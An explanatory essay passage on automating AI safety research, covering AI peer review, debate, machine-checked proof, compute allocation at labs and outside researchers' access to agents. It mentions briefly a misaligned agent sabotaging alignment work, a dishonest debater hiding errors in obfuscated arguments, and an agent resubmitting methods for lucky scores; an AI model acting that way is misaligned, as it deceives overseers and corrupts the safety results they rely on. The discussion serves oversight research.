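In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike argues that these difficulties are manageable. As in his 2022 proposal, people only have to align a system about as good as they are at alignment research, so they could still read and understand what it did. He adds that many parts of alignment have measures that agents can work on, including weak-to-strong supervision and automated audits of a model's behavior.

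Leike concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though its research on overseeing more capable systems focused on them for much of 2025. The team doesn't really know why, but its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it had labels for don't benefit from reasoning. Where agents lack judgment, he would again have them try many things and keep what works, but also replicate the most interesting results many times.

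Replication can catch some errors. The winning method on a leaderboard of 150 noisy scores probably owes part of its lead to luck, and an agent can measure how much by rerunning it, which takes no human time. But a reply published under the post explains that replication won't catch errors of judgment that the agents share. Science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticize one another. If one model or a few closely related ones do all the research, they can repeat the same error every time. Reviewers also can't isolate the fuzzy judgments and check only those, because an agent makes dozens of them, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, in writing a single program.

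Leike answered that people would keep evaluating the important results for some time, and could correct for shared errors by changing the agents' instructions. He thought most of the small judgments don't matter much, but agreed that getting models to do better on fuzzy tasks is one of the plan's biggest weak points. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that automation will go badly wrong in the near future. It gives less support to the claim that compute can replace researchers, because it depends on researchers having time to evaluate the important results.

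### Other models as reviewers

One way to save that time is to let agents do the reviewing. Gusev and Bernal Neira had an agent with no memory of the work review every result. Agents found every error that the two know of, including some major ones, before any person had looked at the results. In one case, agents had written a program to check solutions to optimization problems and reported verified results for 269 of 289 test problems. Another agent later found that the program accepted steps it should have rejected. Only 188 of the results remained verified, and a new run with the repaired program raised the number to 203.

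In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had leading models and two commercial review tools check them. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. Human peer reviewers don't set a high standard, since they miss most planted errors and agree with one another only weakly, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira.

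Litvak's systems found more errors together because they missed different ones. More copies of similar models help much less. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a finding that a panel of nine model judges can be worth only about two independent votes. Using models from several developers is better, but the figure of 93 makes this look more effective than it is, because an error counted as found if any system reported it. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which someone would have to sort from the real errors.

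Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This is worrying for safety assessments, because their most serious flaw may be a test that nobody thought to run. Because a person planted the errors, they were all ones that people already knew how to recognize, so the experiment can't show how AI reviewers would do on the errors that Bowkis and colleagues worry about most.

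### Debate and other forms of scalable oversight

Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge well alone. In debate, the best-known method, two AIs argue about an answer before a human judge, who doesn't have to understand the whole answer if one of them can point to the step where it goes wrong.

Debate helps people somewhat. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants, using expert-level questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, so they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this is no evidence that the benefit carried over. When weaker AI models replaced the human judges, they didn't improve, which counts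 against relying on compute instead of people for oversight.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging about AI judges. Its judge saw a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument, and the judge's verdict served as a reward for training the stronger model. This difference in the judge's task may explain why the two papers disagree. The debate paper also summarizes a 2025 study of four oversight games. For a given gap in ability, debate succeeded more often than the other three, but all four succeeded less often as the system under oversight got stronger.

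Theorists have also worked on a known weakness of debate, the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater can present reasoning so long and complicated that the honest debater knows it contains a mistake but can't find it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives rules for debate with worst-case guarantees, and proves that in a technical sense nobody can improve on them without further assumptions about how people judge.

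Such guarantees cover how judgments on small questions add up to a verdict on a large one. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the small questions in a safety assessment will be hard to judge, such as how relevant an experiment on a small deceptive model is to a much larger one. Splitting the problem still helps if each part is easier than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues also object that debate treats an argument as a chain of deductions, while an assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another, like those of the ten papers with a shared theory. They don't think any existing method combines such probabilities well.

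One of their proposals would reduce how much people have to read. An agent would condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and a second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. More accurate predictions would indicate a better summary. People could then concentrate on the new studies, though an error shared by all the original research would presumably remain in the summary.

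### Generalization from easier tasks

Researchers could train agents on tasks that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over to harder tasks, instead of improving human judgment on the harder tasks. For example, they could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design an experiment that shows whether a new model is honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will have learned to predict the wrong thing. Researchers can't easily find this out because they can't reliably grade the new experiment, which is why they trained the agent on the easier task.

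Models already perform well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but this is weak evidence about tasks on which human feedback is unreliable. Some people take it as a sign that good judgment will follow from training on enough gradable problems. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are good at judging writing, so models could have learned it directly from human feedback.

A better test is to pretend that a task is harder to grade than it is. Carlsmith suggests training a model on the easiest physics problems, checking how well it does on the next level, and using the result to estimate how it will do on a level people can't grade. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research finished after a model's training data ends, so that researchers know how it turned out but the results aren't in the training data. Agents could run many such tests, and most of the work would require compute rather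 than researchers' time. The tests would still need a correct answer to compare with, so they couldn't cover questions that the whole field has got wrong.

### Machine-checked proof

Where proof is possible, it saves more review than any of these methods. Mathematicians needed months to check Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, proved the theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Readers only have to check that the very short statement at the end is Fermat's.

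Formal proof now works for ordinary software too. Experts used to need years to prove that a program was free of certain errors. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs and check for crashes. Claude's proofs cover every possible input to such a test, up to a size limit, not just the ones tried.

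People didn't have to invent a definition of success, because a program either crashes or doesn't. But the no-crash guarantee is quite narrow, and a library that meets it could still return wrong answers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee applies to 239 test programs and to inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

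Once an agent also writes the definition of success, people have to check that definition. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates three questions about AI-written code that comes with a proof: whether the proof checker accepts it, whether the proof refers to the specification at all, and whether the specification captures what people wanted. A specification that is true of every number passes the first two tests but guarantees nothing. Gusev and Bernal Neira face this problem too. Some of their agents' results have Lean proofs, but the two researchers haven't yet confirmed that the formal statements match what the drafts claim.

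Honesty has no definition as clear as "does not crash", but alignment researchers could already use proofs to check the software around their experiments, such as the programs that isolate agents from the internet or hide test answers from them. A proof could show that an agent can't read the answers through a memory error, but it wouldn't stop the agent from resubmitting the same method until it got a lucky score.

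## Competition with capabilities research for agents and chips

Safety researchers have to compete for compute, which Premise 5 treats as the last scarce input. Frontier labs use the same agents and chips for capabilities research, the work of making AI more capable. For example, the agents that proved software free of crashes can also help build the next model. Faster safety research is worth less if capabilities research speeds up even more.

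Capabilities research at Anthropic has already sped up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied the company for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The speed estimate is shaky, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). There seems to be no similar estimate for safety research, so comparing the two fields means relying on forecasts.

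### Which field gains more from agents

Wehner forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before most areas of safety research do. A field is ten times faster when it makes as much progress in one year as it would in ten years with today's tools. The forecast does not include dates.

Wehner picked five areas of each kind and rated them from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means AI could speed up the area more easily. The scores combine Wehner's ratings with those of three chatbots. The table shows the average for each field and the weight Wehner gave each factor.

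| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labor, not compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering, not new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Data to train agents on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
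| **Weighted average** | | **5.2** | **6.4** |

Capabilities researchers can usually see within hours or days whether a change made training cheaper or raised a score, and companies can sell the improvement. The sabotage row reflects the worry that a misaligned agent would have a reason to do alignment research badly but not to hold back capabilities research.

The two heaviest factors nearly cancel. Better feedback adds 1.2 points to the lead of capabilities research, and its greater dependence on compute takes away 1.1. Most of the remaining lead comes from the need for insight, the risk of sabotage and companies' incentives. Reversing the result would require raising the compute factor's weight from 2.5 to about 5.4. The two averages would be almost equal if safety research had feedback as good as that of capabilities research, which is a good argument for having researchers spend time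 building measures.

Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly. A more basic problem is that a weighted average lets a high score on one factor make up for a low score on another. Research on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model, scores only 2.1 on compute but 5.4 overall, partly because its feedback is clear. If a lack of chips limits that research, clear feedback can't make up for it. The same problem affects alignment theory, which scores a perfect 10 on compute because it needs none, but 1.4 on feedback. Agents could produce a lot of theory without anyone knowing which parts were right.

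People who expect agents to speed up safety research more than capabilities research argue that capabilities research depends more on compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a lab's research labor grows tenfold and its chips stay the same, capabilities research goes 3.5 times faster. In a safety field with exponents of 0.9 for labor and 0.1 for compute, the same increase makes research 7.9 times faster. That field could keep pace with capabilities research even if its labor grew only 4.1-fold.

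But labs don't hold their chips fixed. Tadepalli points out that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive, and calculates that, with this extra compute counted, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. If capabilities research gets ten times the labor and 2.5 times the chips, it goes 5.4 times faster, and safety research needs 6.5 times the labor to match it. That might still be possible if agents could do nearly all safety work, but if people have to do 20% of it, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 5x. Capabilities research needs some human work too, but probably less, because it has clearer feedback.

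Wehner's scores for safety and capabilities research are almost even on task length, but this factor may come to favor safety. To find out whether a new model is better at month-long jobs, a lab has to let it work for months or find a quicker substitute test, while researchers can study many kinds of dishonesty in short conversations. Safety has less of an advantage over pretraining research, where researchers can measure how well a model predicts text, and it has no advantage when the safety failures being studied appear only when an agent works for days.

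The compute argument is strongest for safety work that agents can already do well, such as fixing failures with good benchmarks. For work that depends on judgment, Wehner's ordering seems more likely to be right.

### The plan to redirect AI labor

Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical safety research at Coefficient Giving in 2024 and now works at METR, described the labs' main answer to this problem in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely increasingly on AI to make later AI safe. In Cotra's version, the warning sign is that AI has automated most AI research at a leading lab. Ten or more years of ordinary progress might then take only one or two. She argues that during this period the lab should move as much AI labor as it can from capabilities to protective work, including alignment and defenses against cyberattacks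 and pandemics.

Cotra would much prefer to stretch the period to ten years or more, and thinks redirection would also be the right use of a slowdown. Either way, the plan needs at least six months or so in which AI is good enough to change safety research but can still be controlled. It also needs agents that are good at more than capabilities research. Cotra is fairly optimistic about this for alignment, because a lot of it resembles ordinary machine learning research, but much less optimistic for subjects like moral philosophy or policy design.

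Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail because companies won't carry it out. When Wiblin recorded the interview in October 2025, none of them had committed a particular share of AI labor to safety, and each would be under enormous pressure to stay ahead of its competitors. A lab with the equivalent of 100,000 excellent researchers might assign 100 of them to safety. This could be more safety labor than it had before, but only 0.1% of the total. The agents could also be misaligned and deliberately do poor safety work, but she considers this failure less likely.

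Large companies also find it hard to change direction suddenly, so Cotra would like labs to raise safety's share in steps as their models improve. An agreement among companies to use half their compute for safety could violate antitrust law, and a government that required this split would need to define safety research and employ auditors with enough technical knowledge to recognize it.

The labs' present behavior supports her doubts. They employ many human researchers who could do safety work, but put most of their research staff on capabilities because a competitor is close behind. The competitor will probably still be close behind when AI does the research. A lab might reply that it would change course if its models became dangerous enough, and that today's aren't. Keeping safety's share of research constant might also be enough if agents sped up both fields equally, because safety research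 would then make as much progress as before for each step in capabilities. But people would still have less time to check the results between models.

The critical period may already have started. Anthropic's safety policy counts acceleration as dramatic when capabilities progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in late 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's public report that Anthropic has already crossed it. If she is right, we can check whether the redirection has begun by looking at how labs divide their compute.

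### Who divides a lab's compute, and how

Company executives decide how much compute safety teams get. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", which it can shift between building models, serving customers and its own internal needs. It adds that demand for compute has historically exceeded capacity. A safety team in such a company has no chips of its own. The company could have used every chip the team gets to earn revenue or train a better model, and the executives who approve the team's requests are also responsible for revenue and models.

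A company's promise of compute for safety research does not guarantee that the researchers will get it. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to give its Superalignment team a fifth of the compute it had secured, over four years. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month, and *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the promised share.

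Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would have covered a shrinking share of the company's compute, because the amount pledged was fixed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is about 21,000 chips, or 1.2% of the 2025 capacity. The share would be higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

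In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its research and development compute went to safety. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, the share was about 6% in the week of July 13–20. AI-driven research and development used about 12%. Outsiders could hardly have worked this out because, as a commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* notes, labs publish little of their work on frontier capabilities.

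Six percent is clearly not a large redirection of compute, but it is hard to say how small it is. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research often needs far less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute doesn't measure its share of effort. A team of fifty people studying small models could use less compute in a year than one large training run. The figure also covers a single week and comes from the company itself. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to give outside evaluators access to verify such numbers. Repeated measurements would be more useful than the first one because they would show whether the share rises as Claude takes over more of the research.

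OpenAI has recently used a lot of compute for safety monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the company paused some frontier training in August and introduced monitoring that adds about 20% compute overhead. So a lab will devote a lot of compute to safety when it thinks its work can't go ahead otherwise. But monitoring protects the systems a lab is building now, and the compute it uses isn't available for research on how to align later ones.

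Several people have proposed binding commitments. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that labs commit to devoting a quarter of their compute to safety once models reach 205 on Epoch AI's capability index, where GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% comes from an analogy with the cost of safety in nuclear plants, so it is more a bargaining position than an estimate of how much compute alignment needs.

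*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting capabilities research instead. Labs would log and classify every job on their chips and publish the totals about every two weeks for an outside auditor to check. In an invented example, the limit cuts capabilities research from 66% of a lab's compute to 20%, and 51% of the compute goes to customers. Most of the freed compute could therefore go to customers, and none of it would have to go to safety research.

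Such a limit could even make it harder to get compute for some alignment research. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably does both, so it would compete with ordinary capabilities research for the 20%. The strict rule makes sense, since companies could otherwise relabel capabilities research as safety work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather misclassify some harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research escape the limit. They would consider dropping the exemption for safety work if it proved too hard to apply.

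Gan's model compares taking compute for safety from capabilities research, which delays better models, with taking it from customers, which reduces service at once. Gan calculates that once capabilities research uses more than about 64% of a lab's compute, customers lose less for the same reduction in risk if the compute comes from capabilities research. One frontier lab's 2026 accounts attribute at least 73% of its compute spending to uses other than serving paying customers. By Gan's calculation, the compute for safety should come from capabilities research, though the threshold varies considerably with assumptions about delay and the effectiveness of safety compute.

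### Chips, money or permission

The supply of AI chips is growing fast. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In November, it estimated that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, though it expects that growth to slow. But demand seems to be growing faster. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a May 2026 finding that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, was outrunning supply. That should push up the price of agents and experiments, although better models may do more with each token.

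Safety researchers can still rent chips for small and medium experiments. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to the same page. At the prices assumed earlier, one of Chen and colleagues' week-long searches on a model with 32 or 72 billion parameters costs up to $48,000, so $5 million would pay for about a hundred of them. Finding people to read and interpret a hundred such searches would be harder. Premise 5 looks false for this kind of work, because researchers run short of good measures and experienced reviewers before they run short of chips.

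Money becomes an obstacle when an outside group needs to train a frontier model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a clarification that this includes the training after pretraining. At 40% of peak speed, 10^26 operations would take about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $175 million at $2.50 an hour. A single training run of that size would cost more than Resolution's entire $160 million grant.

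The same $175 million is small for a frontier lab. It is about 0.35% of the $50 billion that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified the company would spend on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training models in one year, also according to Epoch AI. Safety's existing 6% share of that would be about $250 million, enough for some 5,000 searches like Chen and colleagues'. A safety team inside a lab therefore probably has enough compute for work on medium-sized models. The company also has the chips and money for larger safety projects, but the team would need executives' permission to do several frontier-scale training runs or use a large share of the chips for months.

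As agents improve, a lab will probably give up more capabilities progress for each chip it assigns to safety. In the model Tadepalli uses, ten times as much research labor makes each additional chip 3.5 times as valuable to capabilities research. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and labs use compute to find those algorithms.

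## Access to agents inside and outside the frontier labs

A safety team inside a lab needs permission from the lab's executives to use more compute. An outside group (a nonprofit, university, government institute or independent researcher without a lab's internal models and chips) has to buy what it needs or find a donor. Depending on the project, it may need unreleased models, affordable use of released ones, permission to inspect and retrain a frontier model, chips for experiments, or software that coordinates many agents. Anyone can buy some of these, but others are almost impossible to get outside a lab at any price.

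OpenAI writes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that some alignment research depends on frontier models and a lot of compute, which makes it hard for independent researchers to do. But OpenAI thinks labs have no comparative advantage in many other useful kinds of research.

### Unreleased models

Lab staff can use a new model before anyone else can buy it, and they run far more agents than any outside safety group. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic in August. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development that month, up from almost none in February. "Leading" means being able to complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Staff did about 90% of the work in collaboration with Claude, which handled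 large chunks under close direction.

*Research acceleration* (2026) similarly reports that by September OpenAI had what it calls an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028 and notes that such a system could also do alignment research. Some of this work probably runs on models that outsiders can also pay to use, so these figures don't measure how much the labs gain from having unreleased models.

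Outsiders mostly get access to unreleased models to test them. METR and Epoch AI both tried Claude Mythos Preview before its release, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. According to Globaia, an outside summary, METR had internal data, staff interviews and benchmark scores for unreleased models for its study of Anthropic. Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams', so they can verify safety practices and report incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access for safety evaluation, but the pilot program appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

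Even the generous version of these programs only lets outsiders inspect the company. An embedded evaluator can check what a lab's agents did last week, but that access doesn't include using a hundred of them to work on the evaluator's own alignment problem.

Some models are available only to selected customers. Anthropic offers its Mythos-class models to life scientists through an access program it is developing with the US government, and has enrolled the first participants. Its Claude Fable models block professional biology and drug development queries because the answers could also help someone do harm, so most biologists and chemists have to use the weaker Opus models. Safety researchers who study whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon may face the same restriction.

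### Released models

Anyone can buy agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. A lab's own researchers don't pay the retail price, though their agents still use chips that could have served paying customers.

In August 2026, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 subscriptions for a year. A standard seat is free, and a premium seat, with five times the usage, costs $15 a month. The head of the research group must be a principal investigator or equivalent at a university or nonprofit research institution, which rules out most people who work alone. According to Anthropic's support pages, a standard seat also comes with $20 a month in API credits. Those credits would run one agent for five hours a month at the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues' agents cost.

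Any researcher can apply for up to $50,000 in credits for a larger project. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported a smaller amount, $30,000, for an earlier round of 50 projects, some of which could also get $2,000 of computing from another company. If outsiders also pay about $4 an hour, $50,000 buys 12,500 agent-hours, more than 15 times what Wen and colleagues used in their main experiment, but it does not cover the experiments themselves.

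These programs are for science in general, and the credits went mostly to biology until August, so an alignment project has to compete with projects in protein design and number theory. Anthropic has a separate route for alignment researchers. According to a 2024 support page, they can email a research plan of two or three sentences, with links to their earlier work.

Discounts matter little to a group that wants ten agents, because ten agents together cost less per hour than one researcher. Discounts begin to matter when a group wants to run hundreds of agents for months.

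### Inspecting and retraining a frontier model

Claude's customers can send it text and get text back, but they can't look at its internal activity or take a copy from partway through training. Lab staff can do both, and some of the most informative experiments require such access. For example, when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, somebody at Anthropic had to provide the checkpoint.

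Outsiders use open-weight models instead, which anyone can download, run and retrain. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open-weight model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

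Other measures give longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looked only at cybersecurity skills. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, covered 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on those with private data. Developers can tune a model toward tests they have seen, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to how open-weight models will do on unfamiliar research problems.

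Open models have other drawbacks besides the lag. A researcher who wants to know why Claude behaves in a certain way may not find out by studying Kimi, which a different company trained on different data. The training data is also usually not public. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and none came with the full recipe for its training data. Researchers can therefore inspect such a model's parameters but often can't trace a bad behavior back to the training examples that caused it.

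Ergo's size is a further obstacle. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Raschka's model gallery. Retraining every parameter usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 17.6 terabytes in total. That would fill 220 chips with 80 gigabytes each, not counting the training data. Methods that train only a small set of added parameters need far less memory, but they also change the model less.

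Still, a lot of good alignment research needs none of this. The Anthropic fellowship, which produced the two studies by Wen and Chen and their colleagues, tells applicants that they will mainly use open-source models and public interfaces. More than 80% of fellows in earlier groups produced papers. An outside group with the same budget could have run most of the experiments in the two studies, because those experiments paired released Claude models with small open-weight ones. It could not have run the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, or the one on the Opus 4.8 checkpoint. Those two trials were a small part of the work, but they were the ones that tested whether agents' methods help at the frontier.

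### Shared funds and chips

Outsiders can rent chips, and several programs give them money or chips. The largest such program for alignment is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, UK AISI puts the project's total funding at £27 million. More than 800 groups and individuals from 42 countries applied to the first round. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some include compute and expert support.

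The funded projects differ in how much they need from a lab. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, which takes very little compute. Two Stanford researchers will test a training method whose results should be easier to predict, and they want to do so at a meaningful scale. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing a new kind of system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. None of the three projects requires access to the internals of a closed frontier model.

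The fund's £27 million is about $36 million. A £1 million grant would pay for nearly 28 week-long searches like those Chen and colleagues ran on mid-sized models, at up to $48,000 each, with nothing left for salaries. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents ran around the clock at $4 an hour each, the whole fund would pay for about 12 days. Most of those agents are presumably not doing safety research, so Anthropic's safety teams are a fairer comparison. Even so, the rough figure of $250 million for safety's share of a year's training spending is about seven times the fund.

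The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, lends chips directly. As of April 2025, its cluster had 256 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and a team to help people use them. Researchers working on the safety of machine learning could use it for free. The cluster matches about 80 H100s in peak speed, while each of Chen and colleagues' week-long searches used 96 H100s. It was therefore big enough for many small projects but not for one large automated search at full speed. CAIS stated on its application form that it gave priority to professors because of limited capacity, and that it was not accepting applications at the time.

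American researchers can also apply to the NAIRR pilot, a government program that provides computing for AI research. It can supply hundreds of H100s or A100s, plus credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, for free, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*. A start-up project lasts up to three months and takes about two weeks to approve. Full projects usually last a year but must pass peer review, which runs in monthly or quarterly cycles, and the best agents may improve substantially during a three-month wait.

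### Software for running many agents

A group that wants to run fifty agents needs software, often called scaffolding, to assign tasks, share results between agents, keep records and detect cheating. Labs have built such systems for their own staff. Outsiders can buy parts of such a system. Claude Code runs coding agents, and Claude Science, which Anthropic introduced in *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), combines common research tools with auditable records and flexible access to computing. They can also start from the code that Wen, Chen and their colleagues released.

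Some people who want to set up an outside group for automated safety research argue that a lack of scaffolding holds outsiders back more than a lack of access to models. They say released models are already useful, but the infrastructure to get good research out of them could take more than two years to build. A group with this infrastructure could start using each new model on the day of its release. They hope good scaffolding could make a current model as useful as the next generation, which would offset much of the labs' head start. Grantmakers, governments and cloud companies could supply several million dollars of compute.

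One objection to automating safety research outside the frontier labs is that the work needs frontier models, chips and tools, so anyone who wants to do it would do better to join a lab that has them. Advocates of outside groups reply that plenty of people already want to work at labs. They argue that an outside group could automate the agendas of many small organizations, which a lab is less likely to do, and that it would not be part of an organization that trains more capable models. They also point out that people founded outside groups for interpretability and model evaluation even though labs do both.

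There is a good case for such a group, but hoping to catch up through scaffolding looks too optimistic. Wang and colleagues' experiments with teams showed that the way agents work together matters, but the gain was modest compared with what a new generation of models can bring. A lab can also copy any scaffolding that outsiders publish and run it on a better model. And scaffolding can't supply judgment that the model lacks. The agents' two papers were rejected even though the agents had tools, chips and unspent money.

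The two-year estimate is probably too long now that agents can write most of the code. If so, an outside group can have decent scaffolding fairly soon, but so can everyone else. The group's advantage would then come from working on problems that labs neglect.

### How much a lag costs

*TasteVal* reports that leading models' efficiency at AI research has lately doubled about every three months. Suppose that this continues and that an outside group's agents are always six months, or two doublings, behind a lab's. The lab's agents would then be four times as efficient, and the outside group would need four times as much chip time to get the same result.

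In general, the disadvantage is 2^(lag / doubling time). The table applies this formula to the lags above and compares the recent pace with the 14-month doubling time that *TasteVal* found for the period before December 2025.

| Lag | Roughly matches | Disadvantage if efficiency doubles every 3 months | Disadvantage if it doubles every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Best open-weight model (Raschka) | 2x | 1.2x |
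| 4 months | Average open-weight lag (Epoch AI) | 2.5x | 1.2x |
| 6 months | Best American open-weight model (Raschka) | 4x | 1.3x |
| 9 months | Lag on private benchmarks | 8x | 1.6x |

The last two columns contain the best argument that the gap is widening. The lag is still six months, which used to be a minor nuisance, but at the new pace it is a fourfold handicap.

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to its codebase in September 2026, and that each engineer added over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). If better agents help a lab build the next agents sooner, and the lab's staff get those first, their advantage grows with each generation. But lines of code are a poor measure of research. Adding 45 times as much code certainly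 doesn't mean making 45 times as many discoveries, and much of that code presumably has nothing to do with safety.

Most outside groups probably face a smaller handicap than the table suggests, because its lags are for open-weight models. A group that buys access to the newest Claude model gets it on release day, so it is behind the lab only by the time the lab spent using the model privately. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, but outsiders can only guess how much earlier. If the lab's lead is a month, the handicap at the fast pace is about 1.3x.

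The open-weight lag may also shrink, but open models seem unlikely to catch up as soon as Mozilla's trends imply. Mozilla fitted the trends to METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete. Open models were about 4.4 months behind, so closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long, but the length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, Raschka's figures show no steady decline in the lag. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and in late 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo were 64 and 175 days behind at release.

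A fourfold handicap also matters much less when experiments are cheap. At the rental prices assumed earlier, quadrupling the chip time for one of Chen and colleagues' small-model searches would raise the bill to $900, which any funded group can afford. For one of the week-long searches on larger models, the bill would rise to as much as $160,000, a large expense for a small nonprofit.

Human work further reduces the disadvantage of having weaker agents. If people do 20% of a project, replacing agents that work at 10 times human speed with agents that work at 40 times raises the overall speedup only from 3.6x to 4.5x, so the group with the faster agents finishes about 27% more work. The lab would get far ahead only on problems where agents do nearly everything, and today those are mostly problems that can be scored automatically.

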